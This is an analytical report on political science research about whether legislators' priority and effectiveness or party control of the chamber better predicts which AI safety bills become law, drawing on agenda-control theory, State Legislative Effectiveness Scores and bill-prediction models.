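# Legislator priority and party control as predictors of whether AI safety bills become law

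## The two explanations and how a bill becomes law

AI safety bills address severe harms from advanced artificial intelligence, such as help with building weapons, large cyberattacks, or the loss of human control over an AI system. Legislators in US states, Congress and other countries have introduced such bills, and most have failed. The category is much narrower than "AI bills", which also cover faked intimate images, hiring software, government use of AI and many study commissions.

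There are two common explanations for why some AI safety bills pass and others do not. The first is that bills pass where they have champions, legislators who give an issue high priority and work to pass bills on it. A bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it and is responsible for moving it through the legislature. Sponsors differ in how much of their time, favours and reputation they put into an issue (legislator priority) and in their proven ability to get their own bills through (legislative effectiveness).

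The other explanation is party control, meaning which party holds the majority in one chamber, or controls both chambers and the executive. Americans call control of all three a trifecta. The majority's leaders decide what the chamber votes on, a power called agenda control, so a bill they dislike may never get a vote however hard its sponsor works. Both explanations can be true at once, and how much each one matters varies by bill. Their relative importance matters to anyone deciding whether to back a particular candidate or a party's bid for the majority.

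### From introduction to signature

Congress and every state legislature except Nebraska's have two chambers, and bills follow broadly the same path through all of them, though the detailed rules vary a good deal.

A bill begins when a member, its sponsor, introduces it. The sponsor has most of the power at this stage, choosing the subject, settling the text (often with outside groups and the legislature's lawyers) and recruiting cosponsors, the members who sign on in support. A sponsor who expects trouble will look for a cosponsor from the other party. Leaders can rarely stop an introduction, but in most chambers the presiding officer or a leadership committee picks the committee that receives the bill, and a hostile committee hurts its chances.

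The sponsor has less control once a bill is in committee. The sponsor can ask for a hearing, bring witnesses and rewrite a clause to win over an opponent, but the chair, who usually owes the post to the majority party, can leave the bill off the schedule. *Setting the Agenda* (Cox and McCubbins, 2005) lists the ways a majority in the US House of Representatives can stop a bill without an open vote on it: a chair refuses to schedule hearings, a committee votes against reporting the bill to the full chamber, the Rules Committee withholds the special rule that sets the terms of debate, or the speaker delays the bill.

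Bills that leave committee need time on the floor, where the whole chamber votes, and leaders control the calendar. In the US House, leaders can also seek a closed rule, which bars amendments, or an open rule, which allows them. The sponsor counts votes, accepts amendments and asks colleagues for favours. Members can in principle overrule their leaders, for instance with a discharge petition, which lets a majority of the House pull a bill out of committee. Cox and McCubbins regard such appeals as a theoretical benchmark because they think organising one usually takes too much effort. Leaders also try hard to avoid what political scientists call a majority roll, in which a bill passes although most of the majority party opposes it.

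The second chamber then has to pass the same text. It has its own committees, its own calendar and sometimes a different majority. The sponsor needs a partner there who will treat the bill as his or her own. If the chambers pass different versions, they must settle the differences, and leaders who want neither version can let the session end without an agreement.

Finally, the governor or president can sign or veto the bill. Legislators can override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber in Congress and most states. Sponsors negotiate with the executive's staff before the bill arrives, and some come back after a veto with a different text. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models). A successor, SB 53, became law the next year, according to *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) by MultiState, a firm that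 tracks state legislation for clients.

Members of Congress can also attach a bill's text to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence authorization, which leaders will not let fail. The attached bill then needs no floor vote of its own, but whoever controls the larger bill must agree to include it.

Suppose a bill must pass five independent stages and has a 75% chance at each. It would become law about 24% of the time. A sponsor skilled enough to raise each chance to 85% would raise the total to about 44%, so a modest advantage at every stage produces a large one overall. But a leader with the power to block the bill at even one stage can reduce its chance to zero.

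### How many AI bills become law

The Vanderbilt AI Law Lab compiles state AI legislation, mainly through the bill-tracking service LegiScan. In *Debunking The Deregulators*, Winters and Weiland (2025) used its database to answer claims that states were overregulating AI companies. They found 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, of which governors had signed 219, or 21%. The other 846 never reached a committee, stalled, lost a floor vote or were vetoed. The data end on 11 August 2025, before California's legislature finished its session and the governor signed SB 53.

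Other organisations give different numbers, mostly because they count different things. Winters and Weiland describe the Vanderbilt list as including everything. *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group in Washington, covers only bills likely to affect private companies' practice. It leaves out bills that mention AI in passing, updates to criminal statutes, and bills on particular areas such as elections, housing and agriculture. *US State AI Legislation*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, is narrower and covers only private-sector governance bills that apply across industries. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, found nearly 600 bills in 45 states. PYMNTS (2025) cited an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures who spoke of roughly 1,000 bills and about 100 laws.

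| Who counted | Bills | Became law | Share | Data up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, in Winters and Weiland | 1,065 | 219 | 21% | 11 August 2025 |
| MultiState | 1,136 | 136 | 12% | 21 November 2025 |
| State legislatures' conference, in PYMNTS | about 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% | autumn 2025 |
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73 | about 12% | late October 2025 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20 | about 9% | autumn 2025 |
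| IAPP, in Winters and Weiland | 56 | 6 | 11% | July 2025 |

Nine of the 20 successes in the Future of Privacy Forum's row were still waiting for a governor's decision when the forum published, so only about 5% of all the bills in that row had been signed by then.

Vanderbilt's rate is the outlier. MultiState listed more bills and had a cut-off three months later, but counted 83 fewer laws. The most likely reason is that an all-inclusive list picks up budget bills and other routine measures that briefly mention AI, and those pass easily. Dates and sessions also affect the totals. Many legislatures have two-year sessions and carry bills over, so the number of bills active in 2025 differs from the number introduced that year. CAID, a research group at the University of Denver, addresses the problem of overly broad lists by separating "Core AI" bills, which have AI as their main subject, from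 "Adjacent AI" bills, where AI is one tool within health care, education or criminal justice.

An AI bill in 2025 therefore had between a one-in-ten and a one-in-five chance of becoming law, without accounting for its sponsor or which party controlled the chamber. MultiState's count for the year before was 99 laws from 635 bills, about 16%, so the number of laws grew more slowly than the number of bills. None of these figures is a base rate for AI safety bills. University of Florida researchers sorted more than 1,000 state AI bills from 2025 by theme and found that the most common was government's own use and oversight of AI, with 223 bills. Each of these lists includes only a handful of bills aimed at catastrophic misuse or loss of control, too few to calculate a stable enactment rate.

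### The median member and the pivotal member

Theories of lawmaking start from a result that the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. It assumes that opinions on an issue fall along a line, and that each member likes a policy less the farther it lies from his or her own favourite point. It also assumes that members vote on two options at a time, that a simple majority decides, and that any member can bring any option to a vote. The favourite point of the middle member, the median, then beats every alternative. Somebody will propose it, if only the median member, so it becomes the chamber's policy. A good sponsor might speed this up, but neither the sponsor nor the party leaders would change the final policy.

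In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel keeps most of this account and adds the rules that require more than a simple majority. A minority of US senators can hold up most bills by filibuster unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate, and a president's veto stands unless two thirds of both chambers override it. In his model, the deciding vote belongs to the member who completes one of those larger majorities. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) go through his example of family leave, which places the members on a line from left to right, with the president at the far right. The current policy lies a little to the right of the median member, so a simple majority wants to move it left. The president vetoes the bill, and an override depends on a member well to the right of the median. That member prefers the current policy to the bill, so the policy stays in place.

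Krehbiel's "gridlock interval" is the stretch of the line on which no policy change can pass. Moderate policies inside it are hard to change, while policies far outside it can move a long way at once, and the coalitions that move them tend to be large and bipartisan. In this theory, which party holds the majority is secondary. Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, concluded that gridlock occurs under both unified and divided government, whatever the strength of the parties. This applies more to Congress than to the states, because most state chambers have no filibuster and the governor's veto is the main hurdle beyond a simple majority.

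### What the majority party can do

Cox and McCubbins reject the assumption that any member can bring any option to a vote. In their procedural cartel theory, members of the majority party cooperate to take the offices that control the agenda (the speakership, the committee chairs, the Rules Committee) and use them to block floor votes on issues that would split the party. Cox and McCubbins compare a legislative party to a law or accounting firm whose senior partners hold these offices. The senior partners keep their offices only while the party keeps its majority, so they want a good legislative record that improves the party's reputation with voters and helps its candidates win. That record includes protecting old laws as well as passing new ones.

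Krehbiel and others had objected that party leaders probably do not matter much if their influence depends on making centrist members vote against their own and their voters' views. That is hard to do, and the other party is pulling the same members the other way. Cox and McCubbins reply that leaders seldom need to do it. Even if every bill that reached the floor ended at the median member's preferred point, with no pressure on anyone's final vote, the majority would still shape policy by choosing which existing policies come up for change. But leaders do need their members' loyalty on procedural votes.

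Negative agenda control is the power to keep a bill off the floor. *Party and Policy in Lineland* (Aldrich, Cox and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact range of policies over which leaders will use it. For example, AI policies can be placed on a scale from 0, meaning no legal duties for developers, to 10, the strictest regime anyone proposes. In this example, the chamber's median member favours 5, and the majority party's median member favours 7.

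If leaders let an issue reach the floor and allow amendments, policy moves to 5. The majority party's median member wants 7, and so prefers any current policy between 5 and 9 to that outcome. Leaders therefore keep issues in that range off the floor. For example, most of the chamber would vote to loosen an existing law at 6 to 5, but leaders prevent the vote because the change would leave most of the majority party worse off. Leaders do want to move existing laws at 3 or 9.5, because both are farther from 7 than 5 is.

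In general, the blocked range lies between F and 2M − F, where F is the chamber median and M is the majority-party median. Its width is twice the distance between the two medians. If the party median is 5.2 instead of 7, the range shrinks to 5–5.4, a tenth of its former width. If the medians are equal, there is no blocked range.

Most AI safety bills try to create a first law rather than loosen an old one, so the current policy sits at or near 0. With the chamber median still at 5, a majority party whose median is 3 blocks a bill only if current policy lies between 1 and 5. The party wants less regulation than the chamber does, but it lets a first law through because 5 is closer to its median than 0 is. A majority party with a median of 2 blocks any change to policies between −1 and 5, which includes 0, so the bill fails. Knowing that the majority party is the less enthusiastic of the two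 is therefore not enough to predict that it will block a first law. It does so only when its median member is closer to having no law than to the law the chamber would write.

Positive agenda control, the power to bring a bill to the floor on terms that suit the majority, is central to John Aldrich and David Rohde's theory of conditional party government. In this theory, party members give their leaders strong powers only when the members agree among themselves and differ from the other party. When both conditions hold, Aldrich and Rohde expect the majority to "skew outcomes away from the center of the whole floor" and towards its own centre.

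The main tool is the closed rule, which lets leaders offer a bill and allow no amendments. In the earlier example, the chamber median is 5, the majority-party median is 7 and there is no law, which counts as 0. If leaders offer a bill at 7 under a closed rule, the chamber's median member would prefer 5 but has to choose between 7 and 0. Because 7 is closer, the bill passes. If a law already exists at 4, the same member will accept nothing beyond 6, so the leaders have to offer a bill just short of 6. The closed rule also lets leaders pass some bills that negative control would stop. If the majority-party median is 2 and there is no law, they can offer a bill at 2 and pass it. Where leaders hold both powers, a sceptical majority may therefore produce a weak law instead of none.

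Moderate members of the majority would prefer 5, so the closed rule leaves them worse off. Aldrich and colleagues give several reasons they might still vote for it. Leaders can assemble a bargain across many issues that leaves every member of the party better off overall. They can reward loyal moderates, and research on the House has found that such members receive a disproportionate share of leaders' campaign contributions. Leaders can also take away good committee seats.

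The cartel theory and the conditional theory disagree less than their names suggest. Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority party can always block bills, but that its power to push them through depends on how much its members agree. They wrote about the US House, where they date the cartel from the rules that Speaker Thomas Reed introduced in 1890. Whether leaders have the same power in a state senate depends on that senate's rules, and researchers have tested this directly at points when majorities or rules changed.

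### Where the parties do not differ

The worked example implies that party control should matter less on issues where the parties do not differ. If control of the chamber passes from a party with a median of 7 to one with a median of 3, and the chamber median is held at 5 for simplicity, the blocked range moves from 5–9 to 1–5, so the new leaders protect a quite different set of policies. If the two parties' medians are instead 5.2 and 4.8, the range moves only from 5–5.4 to 4.6–5, and the change of majority would affect hardly any bills.

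PYMNTS reviewed state AI bills and found that those against AI-made intimate images and child abuse material often had support from both parties, while others divided them. If the theory is right, a change of majority should affect the divisive bills and make little difference to the rest. Whether AI safety bills divide the parties is an empirical question, and the answer can change as the parties take positions.

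Leaders still matter when policy differences are small. Floor time is scarce, and because the sponsor gets the credit for a bill, leaders have reasons to favour their own side even when they do not object to a bill's content. According to student notes on the archived website Wikisum, Cox and McCubbins argue in an earlier book that agenda control lets the majority favour bills sponsored by its own members. A minority-party sponsor may therefore do badly even on an issue that both parties like. A common response is to hand the bill to an ally in the majority, which helps the bill but makes the original sponsor's record look worse.

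### The legislator as policy entrepreneur

These models all give the sponsor little role. In them, each legislator has a preferred policy and a vote, and a bill appears whenever someone would gain from it. In a real legislature, someone has to notice the problem, learn enough about it to write a workable bill, and then spend months on it while putting off other work.

John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied policymaking in Washington, popularised the term "policy entrepreneur" in a 1984 book. It describes someone who puts time, energy, reputation or money into a policy idea in the hope of a later return. Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems that get attention, solutions that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as elections and public mood. Occasionally a window of opportunity opens in which an entrepreneur with a solution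 ready can join all three, but it closes quickly.

Kingdon was thinking of a large national system, in which no one was powerful enough to bring the streams together alone and new ideas took a long time to become acceptable. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, a post on later research, notes that entrepreneurs seem to have more opportunities in smaller-scale policymaking, and that some shorten the wait by borrowing a solution that is well regarded elsewhere. If that is right, one determined legislator should matter more in a state legislature than in Congress.

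Kingdon's idea fits the sponsor explanation well, but his entrepreneurs can be lobbyists, researchers or agency officials as well as elected officials. Evidence that an advocacy group's years of work led to an AI law would support Kingdon's theory without showing that the sponsor mattered, because another capable member might have carried the same bill. The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight, because people notice entrepreneurs mainly after the policy window has opened and the bill has passed.

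### Predicting, causing and adding one more

Showing that champions make bills pass takes more evidence than showing that their bills pass more often, and the advice to elect another champion needs further evidence. The same is true for party control.

One fact predicts another if knowing the first improves a guess about the second. In the Vanderbilt figures, for example, a state's 2024 presidential vote helps predict whether a bill became law. Winters and Weiland report that 448 of the 1,065 bills, and 136 of the 219 laws, came from states that Donald Trump won. About 30% of the bills in those states became law by August, compared with about 13% elsewhere.

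This does not show that Republican voters or legislators cause AI bills to pass. The data stop before California's governor had acted on most of that year's bills. Members in some large Democratic states introduce far more bills than they expect to pass, which lowers the passage rate without lowering the number of laws. The bills probably differ too, with more task forces in some states and more duties on companies in others. A state's presidential vote is also an imperfect guide to which party controls its legislature. An ideal test of the effect of party control would compare the outcome with that of the same bill, from the same sponsor in the same year, under the other majority.

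Nobody can observe that, and votes are a poor substitute. Wikisum's *Krehbiel* summarises a 1993 article in which he complained that scholars see a 60–40 vote along party lines and conclude that party affects voting. Members may vote together because they already agreed, without any influence from the party. Votes can also hide party influence. In cartel theory, effective leaders keep the bills they oppose from coming to a vote, so the roll calls contain little trace of their power.

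Marginal value is the difference that one more legislator, or one more majority, would make. It can be small even when the cause has a large effect. Suppose that a party's majority raises a bill's chance of becoming law by 20 percentage points, and that one additional seat has a 2% chance of deciding who holds the majority. The seat then adds 0.4 points to the bill's chance through party control. If the seat had a 50% chance of deciding the majority, it would add 10 points.

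A champion's marginal value depends on who would have taken up the bill otherwise. If a champion raises a bill's chance of becoming law from 10% to 20%, the effect looks like 10 points. But if a colleague, or whoever would otherwise have held the champion's seat, would have raised it to 14%, the champion adds only 6. These numbers are invented to illustrate that the answer depends on how close the majority is and how scarce capable sponsors are. A second champion in the same chamber probably adds less than the first, unless the second belongs to the other party or chairs the committee where the bills get stuck.

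### Why priority is hard to measure

Party control is easy to observe, since anyone can look up who holds a chamber. Priority, the share of a legislator's limited time, favours and reputation that goes into one issue, is harder to observe because most of that effort happens in private conversations. Researchers have to infer it from evidence such as bills introduced, speeches, hearings requested and survey answers, all of which a member who wants to look busy can produce with little effort. A member who introduces ten AI bills may be committed to the issue, or may expect none of them to advance.

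Effectiveness scores rate legislators by how far their own bills advance, so a high score can reflect skill, effort or a sensible choice of bills. Skilled legislators also tend to avoid bills that look likely to fail. When one of them takes up an AI safety bill and it passes, that may be partly because the bill was already likely to pass.

A sponsor's position is harder to account for. Committee chairs get their bills heard because they are chairs, and members of the majority have better odds than members of the minority, whoever they are. Leaders also give important bills to members they trust, so who sponsors a successful bill depends partly on the leaders' decision to pass it. A study that compares sponsors without adjusting for this will credit them with the majority's work. But members become chairs partly because they are good at legislating, so a study that removes everything associated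 with being a chair also removes some of the effect of skill.

A bill's progress can also raise the priority its sponsor gives it, which makes it harder to tell whether priority helped the bill pass. A legislator whose AI bill clears its first committee has a reason to put more time into it, and journalists start to call him or her a leader on the issue. By the time the bill is law, its sponsor looks like a champion, partly because the bill advanced. Cleaner comparisons hold some factors constant by looking at the same legislator before and after the majority changes hands, or at the same legislator's bills on a favourite issue and on a routine one. A measure of priority is also more convincing when researchers took it before the bill's outcome was known.

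## The records of individual legislators

The most direct evidence of legislators' ability to pass bills is what happened to their earlier ones. In *Legislative Effectiveness in the American States*, Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2025) used state legislatures' online archives to trace about 1.8 million bills from 1987 to 2018. From these histories they calculated 80,344 State Legislative Effectiveness Scores, one for each legislator in each two-year term, covering 97 state chambers. Coverage is close to complete only from 2003, because few states have older records online.

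The method adapts one that Volden and Wiseman developed for Congress. Legislators get credit only for moving their own bills forward, not for blocking a colleague's bill, questioning officials or helping constituents.

### How the score works

The researchers count each member's bills at five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the member's own chamber, and enactment. They also weight the bills by importance, counting a commemorative bill as 1, an ordinary substantive bill as 5, and a significant substantive bill as 10. They identified the significant bills partly from newspaper coverage.

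At each stage they divide the member's weighted total by the total for the whole chamber, which gives the member's share of the chamber's activity. They then average the five shares and multiply by the number of members, so that the average member scores 1. In symbols:

Score = (N ÷ 5) × (b/B + c/C + a/A + p/P + w/W)

N is the number of members. The lowercase letters are the member's weighted counts of bills introduced (b), acted on in committee (c), acted on beyond committee (a), passed by the chamber (p) and enacted (w). The capital letters are the chamber's totals for the same five stages.

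In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members where every bill is substantive, the weight of 5 cancels out. One member has 20 of the 1,000 introductions (2%), 10 of the 400 committee actions (2.5%), 6 of the 300 later actions (2%), 5 of the 250 passages (2%) and 4 of the 160 laws (2.5%). The shares add up to 11%, or 0.11. Multiplying this by 100/5, or 20, gives a score of 2.2, a little more than twice the average.

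Stages that few bills reach count for more because the chamber total at those stages is smaller. One more bill from this member would raise the score by about 0.02 if it went nowhere and by about 0.33 if it became law. The member would need about 17 bills that went nowhere to gain as much as from one law, so introducing bills just to increase the score raises it only slightly. A bill that fails at the last stage still adds a good deal to the score. Under this method, California's vetoed SB 1047 would bring its sponsor credit at every stage except the last.

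Each score compares a member with others in the same chamber and term. Bucchianeri and colleagues warn against comparing a Virginia legislator who scored 1.53 in the late 1990s with a Tennessee legislator who scored 2.04 in 2018, because the two worked under different rules and with different agendas. The average score is 1 in every chamber and term, however many laws pass. Researchers can therefore use the scores to identify members who get bills through, but not to test whether a chamber with more such members passes more laws.

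The researchers checked the scores by having assistants read the histories of 49,037 bills. The computer had coded 95.2% of them correctly, and corrections to the code raised the figure above 99%. The researchers also compared the scores with rankings that a North Carolina research centre had compiled from surveys between 2005 and 2012. The scores explained about half of the variation in those rankings and did better than the share of a member's bills that become law. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from leaders who have great influence but sponsor few bills.

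### Who scores well in the states

Bucchianeri and colleagues ran a regression on 72,888 of the scores to estimate the difference associated with each characteristic when the others are equal. Majority-party members scored 0.370 higher than minority members, or 58% of the average minority member's score of 0.636. Committee chairs scored a further 0.507 higher.

The 58% understates the majority's full advantage, because the regression counts the benefit of a chair separately and chairs mostly go to the majority. The averages allow a rough estimate of the whole gap. If the majority holds 60% of the seats, the minority averages 0.636, and the chamber averages 1, then majority members average about 1.24, nearly twice the minority's figure. Part of this larger gap reflects seniority and other differences between the two groups.

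The gap also varies a good deal between states, and is wider where the parties are far apart and where the rules let the majority control the calendar. *Legislative Effectiveness and Institutional Design* (Howard and Provins, 2026) splits the scores by stage of the legislative process and finds that rules can help a party at one stage and hinder it at another.

A large advantage for the majority party means its members get more of their own bills through. A given bill could still pass if the chamber changed hands, because a member of the new majority might sponsor it.

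A legislator's score rises slowly with experience, by about 0.032 per additional term, or 3% of the average score. At that rate, it would take nearly 12 terms to match the coefficient for being in the majority party. The raw averages rise fastest in the first three terms, and after that mainly committee chairs continue to improve.

Moderates also have higher scores, which fits Duncan Black's median theory. A member's score falls by 0.114 for each unit of distance from the chamber's median on a standard scale of ideology. It is less clear from the state data what moderates do differently. In a paper in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*, Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz used cosponsorship, votes and the positions of interest groups to place 1,007 proposals in Congress on the same scale as the members. They report that effective members propose policies close to the median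 even when they would prefer something else. If this holds for state legislatures, any sponsor willing to compromise on the text could gain some of the moderates' advantage.

Together, the characteristics in the regression explain only 13% of the variation in state scores. The other 87% is a mixture of skill, effort, luck and the choice of easy or hard bills. The standard deviation of the scores, which measures their spread, is about 1.1, three times the majority coefficient. Many minority members must therefore outscore many majority members, so a sponsor's party is a poor substitute for the sponsor's record.

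Lollis and Makse, in another paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, measured how evenly success is spread across the members of each state chamber. They found that many members contribute to routine lawmaking, but a much smaller group succeeds with the most important bills. Averages over all bills may not show this difference. An AI safety bill that large companies oppose is closer to an important bill than a routine one, so it may depend more on its sponsor than the typical state bill does.

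### Committee chairs in the US House and Senate

Volden and Wiseman (2018), in *Legislative Effectiveness in the United States Senate*, calculated scores for both chambers of Congress from 1973 to 2015, using the same five stages and weights. The table compares their estimates with those of Bucchianeri and colleagues for the states. Each number is the extra score associated with a position, other things equal. The average member scores 1.

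| Position | State lower chambers | State upper chambers | US House | US Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-party member | 0.362 | 0.387 | 0.473 | 0.408 |
| Committee chair | 0.609 | 0.307 | 3.122 | 1.088 |
| Subcommittee chair | not estimated | not estimated | 0.760 | 0.180 |

Belonging to the majority gives a similar advantage in all four columns, but chairing a committee helps a House member almost three times as much as a senator. The House is larger and relies more on its committees, while individual senators have more ways to advance or obstruct a bill. Scores also vary more in the House, where the standard deviation is 1.58, compared with 1.02 in the Senate.

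State committee chairs gain far less from the position than US House chairs do, partly because chairs are much more common in state legislatures. About a quarter of the state legislators in the regression chaired a committee, compared with 23 of the 435 US House members in 2019–20.

A large lead in the score can amount to very few laws. Vanderbilt University (2021) reported that in 2019–20, House committee chairs had an average of 1.3 of their own bills become law, and subcommittee chairs had 0.6. It described this as part of a decline in chairs' power.

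Members of Congress increasingly pass their ideas inside other bills. In work from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, Kroeger, Volden and colleagues searched 30 years of federal laws for the text of bills that members had introduced separately. They found that more bills now become law this way than on their own, and that members who succeed with one method also tend to succeed with the other. The Center's original effectiveness scores don't count these bills, so they understate what sponsors achieve, but they seem to rank sponsors reasonably well. Bucchianeri and colleagues considered a similar search infeasible for state legislatures.

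Moderate legislators have no clear general advantage in Congress. Volden and Wiseman found no reliable effect of a legislator's distance from the median in either chamber. Buhr, Volden and Wiseman later separated the parties and found that moderate Republicans pass more bills than conservative ones, even when Republicans hold the majority, but that liberal Democrats pass more than moderate Democrats. They attribute the conservative Republicans' poor results to lower seniority, fewer committee chairs and fewer attempts to build coalitions with Democrats.

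### Position and ability

Berry and Fowler (2018), in *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs*, separated the effect of a committee post from the ability that helps a member win it. They compared the same members of Congress in terms with and without a committee position, so permanent traits such as talent or education could not explain the differences. They looked at effectiveness scores, campaign contributions and the value that lobbyists appear to place on access to the member. Chairing a committee made a large difference, while an ordinary seat made little.

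The timing supports this reading. Berry and Fowler report in *The power of committee chairs* that a member's score is flat in the years before becoming chair, jumps when the member takes the post, and stays high while the member holds it. If leaders were simply promoting members who were already becoming more effective, scores would start to rise before the appointment.

Much of the chairs' lead therefore comes from holding the position, although part of it may arise because leaders give chairs bills they have already decided to pass.

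*If we want to improve lawmaking*, an essay on LegBranch, a website about Congress, uses "Chair Boost" to mean the amount a member's score rises just by becoming chair. The essay warns against confusing this advantage with a greater capacity to make laws. If a chair uses scarce committee time for his or her own bills, other members' bills get less of it, and the chamber as a whole may pass no more bills than before.

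The two explanations for why bills pass each partly account for the chair effect, because becoming a chair normally requires both personal standing and membership in the majority party. If a change in party control made an AI safety champion chair of the relevant committee, the champion would benefit both from being in the majority and from being chair.

There is also good evidence that some differences between legislators are personal. Bucchianeri and colleagues checked how well a state legislator's score in one term predicted the score in the next. The correlation was 0.66 where party control stayed the same (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was 0.38 among members who moved from the minority to the majority and 0.40 among those who moved the other way.

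Party cannot explain the last two figures, because everyone in each group went through the same change. Members who had done relatively well before the change still tended to do relatively well after it, but the relationship is moderate. Based on the squared correlations, the earlier score accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in the later one after a change of control, compared with 44% without a change. The 44% figure is probably inflated, partly because members who stay in the majority often keep their committee chairs. The group also includes both parties, so the lasting gap between majority and minority raises the correlation.

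A legislator's record may also persist partly for reasons other than skill. Some legislators introduce many bills every year, or specialise in small local measures that nobody opposes, and they will continue to do so under any majority.

Moving to another legislature is a harder test of a member's record, because members lose their posts and seniority. Volden and Wiseman studied senators who had served in the House. House service alone made no reliable difference, but senators who had been effective in the House tended to be effective in the Senate too. They estimated that a former House member whose effectiveness score had averaged 3 there would score about 0.3 more in the Senate than a similar colleague without House service, while one who had averaged 1 would have almost no advantage.

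Legislators' state records also predict their performance in Congress. Using effectiveness scores from 46 states, Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman found in a Center for Effective Lawmaking paper that highly effective legislators from more professional state legislatures became more effective members of Congress than colleagues without that background. These members introduced more bills, and more important ones, as more senior members do. Not everyone with state experience had this advantage.

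Dobson, Volden and Wiseman studied the campaigns of more than 800 members of the House and found that those who had campaigned on working with the other party became more effective lawmakers, especially in their first terms. These studies are useful to anyone choosing between candidates because the state record and the campaign both come before the results in Congress, so those results cannot have caused them.

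### General skill and priority for one issue

A member can earn a score of 2.2 entirely from bills on roads and water, so the score does not show whether that member would spend months on an AI safety bill or introduce one and leave it in committee. Volden and Wiseman note in Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership* that the scores also do not assess what is in the bills. A highly effective legislator could be the best person to pass an AI safety bill or to repeal one.

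Scores for single issues would come closer to measuring priority. For Congress, Vanderbilt University describes rankings of members within 21 issue areas. State scores by issue are still being developed, according to a researcher on the project interviewed in *Can we make legislators more effective?*, from the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington. Even finished scores will be an imprecise measure of priority on AI safety, because each of the 21 areas is far broader than that subject. Most members also have only a few bills in any one area, so a single success or failure could change a member's rank a great deal.

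In a study from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, Volden and Wiseman examined whether members of Congress who concentrated on fewer issues passed more bills between 1973 and 2016. The most effective members had balanced portfolios, neither scattered over many areas nor confined to one. Most members specialised too little to be as effective as they could be. Specialising helped more in the House than in the Senate, and more for subcommittee chairs than for committee chairs, but its value has declined in recent Congresses.

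This evidence partly supports the champion explanation. Developing expertise seems to help, but devoting everything to one issue does not seem to produce a high overall score. However, the study measures success across all of a member's bills, so a legislator who gave most of their time to one difficult AI bill might score poorly and still raise that bill's chances more than anyone else could have.

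Sponsors can also improve a bill's prospects by recruiting cosponsors from the other party. Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman found that members of Congress who attract a larger share of cosponsors from the opposing party are more effective, whether they are in the majority or the minority. The benefit was greatest in committee and on the floor. Members who cosponsor the other party's bills attract more cosponsors from that party in return. Dobson (2025) extended the analysis to 401,720 bills in 43 state legislatures between 2009 and 2018 and found the same positive relationship overall, though it varied widely between states.

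It is uncertain whether bipartisan cosponsors help a bill pass. They may persuade a sceptical chair to hold a hearing, but uncontroversial bills also attract cosponsors from both parties and would pass more easily anyway. A simple count of cosponsors would also rank a sponsor who collects 20 signatures for a bill that everyone likes above one who recruits a single reluctant opponent for a divisive AI bill.

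Some of what looks like a legislator's own skill also comes from experienced staff. Crosson, Lorenz, Volden and Wiseman studied House offices from 1994 to 2013 and found that members with more experienced legislative staff advanced more bills, and more significant ones. Larger staffs generally did not help. The benefit went mainly to committee chairs, who could use the expertise, and to the newest members, who lacked it. A new legislator with a strong interest in AI but no legislative experience might therefore gain more from one experienced aide than from several less experienced ones.

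### Predicting which bills advance

Effectiveness scores rate legislators, while other studies test how well a bill's sponsor, committee and wording predict whether it becomes law. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2016) did this for 68,863 bills in Congress between 2001 and 2015, of which only about 4% became law. He trained each model on earlier Congresses and tested it on the next one, as a real forecaster would have to.

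He compared models that used different information. Some used context, such as the size of the sponsor's party, the sponsor's years in Congress and committee posts, the number of cosponsors, and the bill's subject and length. The text models compared the bill's sentences with those of past bills that succeeded or failed. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful bill above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

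| Information in the model | Bill as introduced | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Context only | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Title only | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Full text only | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Context and text together | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On the day of introduction, context predicts better than text, and adding the text improves the result only slightly. The large improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because a revised text is itself a sign that the bill is advancing. In 87% of cases the text never changed because the bill went no further. Some bills also change completely. The Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, began as a short bill about housing taxes for members of the armed services and was 906 pages long shortly before it became law. Nay's model gave it a 23% chance of becoming law at first and 60% by the end.

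Nay also estimated how much each variable affected the predictions when the others were held constant. A bill's chances were much higher if its sponsor belonged to the majority party, and they rose with the number of terms the sponsor had served. At introduction, the sponsor's party and the bill's text had similarly strong effects. Nay cautions that these estimates are not causal. The model also has no measure of the sponsor's past success, so it can't distinguish skilled from unskilled sponsors with the same party, seniority and committee posts, and it can't be used to compare the effects of party and skill.

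*How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) included each sponsor's identity, party and effectiveness score, using the researchers' own version of the score. The researchers worked for FiscalNote, a company that sells legislative data, and built models for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from about a million bills. The models predicted floor action, meaning that a bill received a recorded floor vote or passed its first chamber. In the average state, 41% of bills did so. This is a much lower bar than enactment, since even a bill that the governor vetoed would count as a success.

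| Information available at introduction | Correct predictions, average across states |
|---|---|
| None (always guess the state's more common outcome) | 68.0% |
| Title and short description | 73.2% |
| Sponsors | 75.9% |
| Committee and basic bill details | 81.0% |
| Sponsors, committee and bill details | 84.6% |
| All of these, plus title and description | 85.9% |

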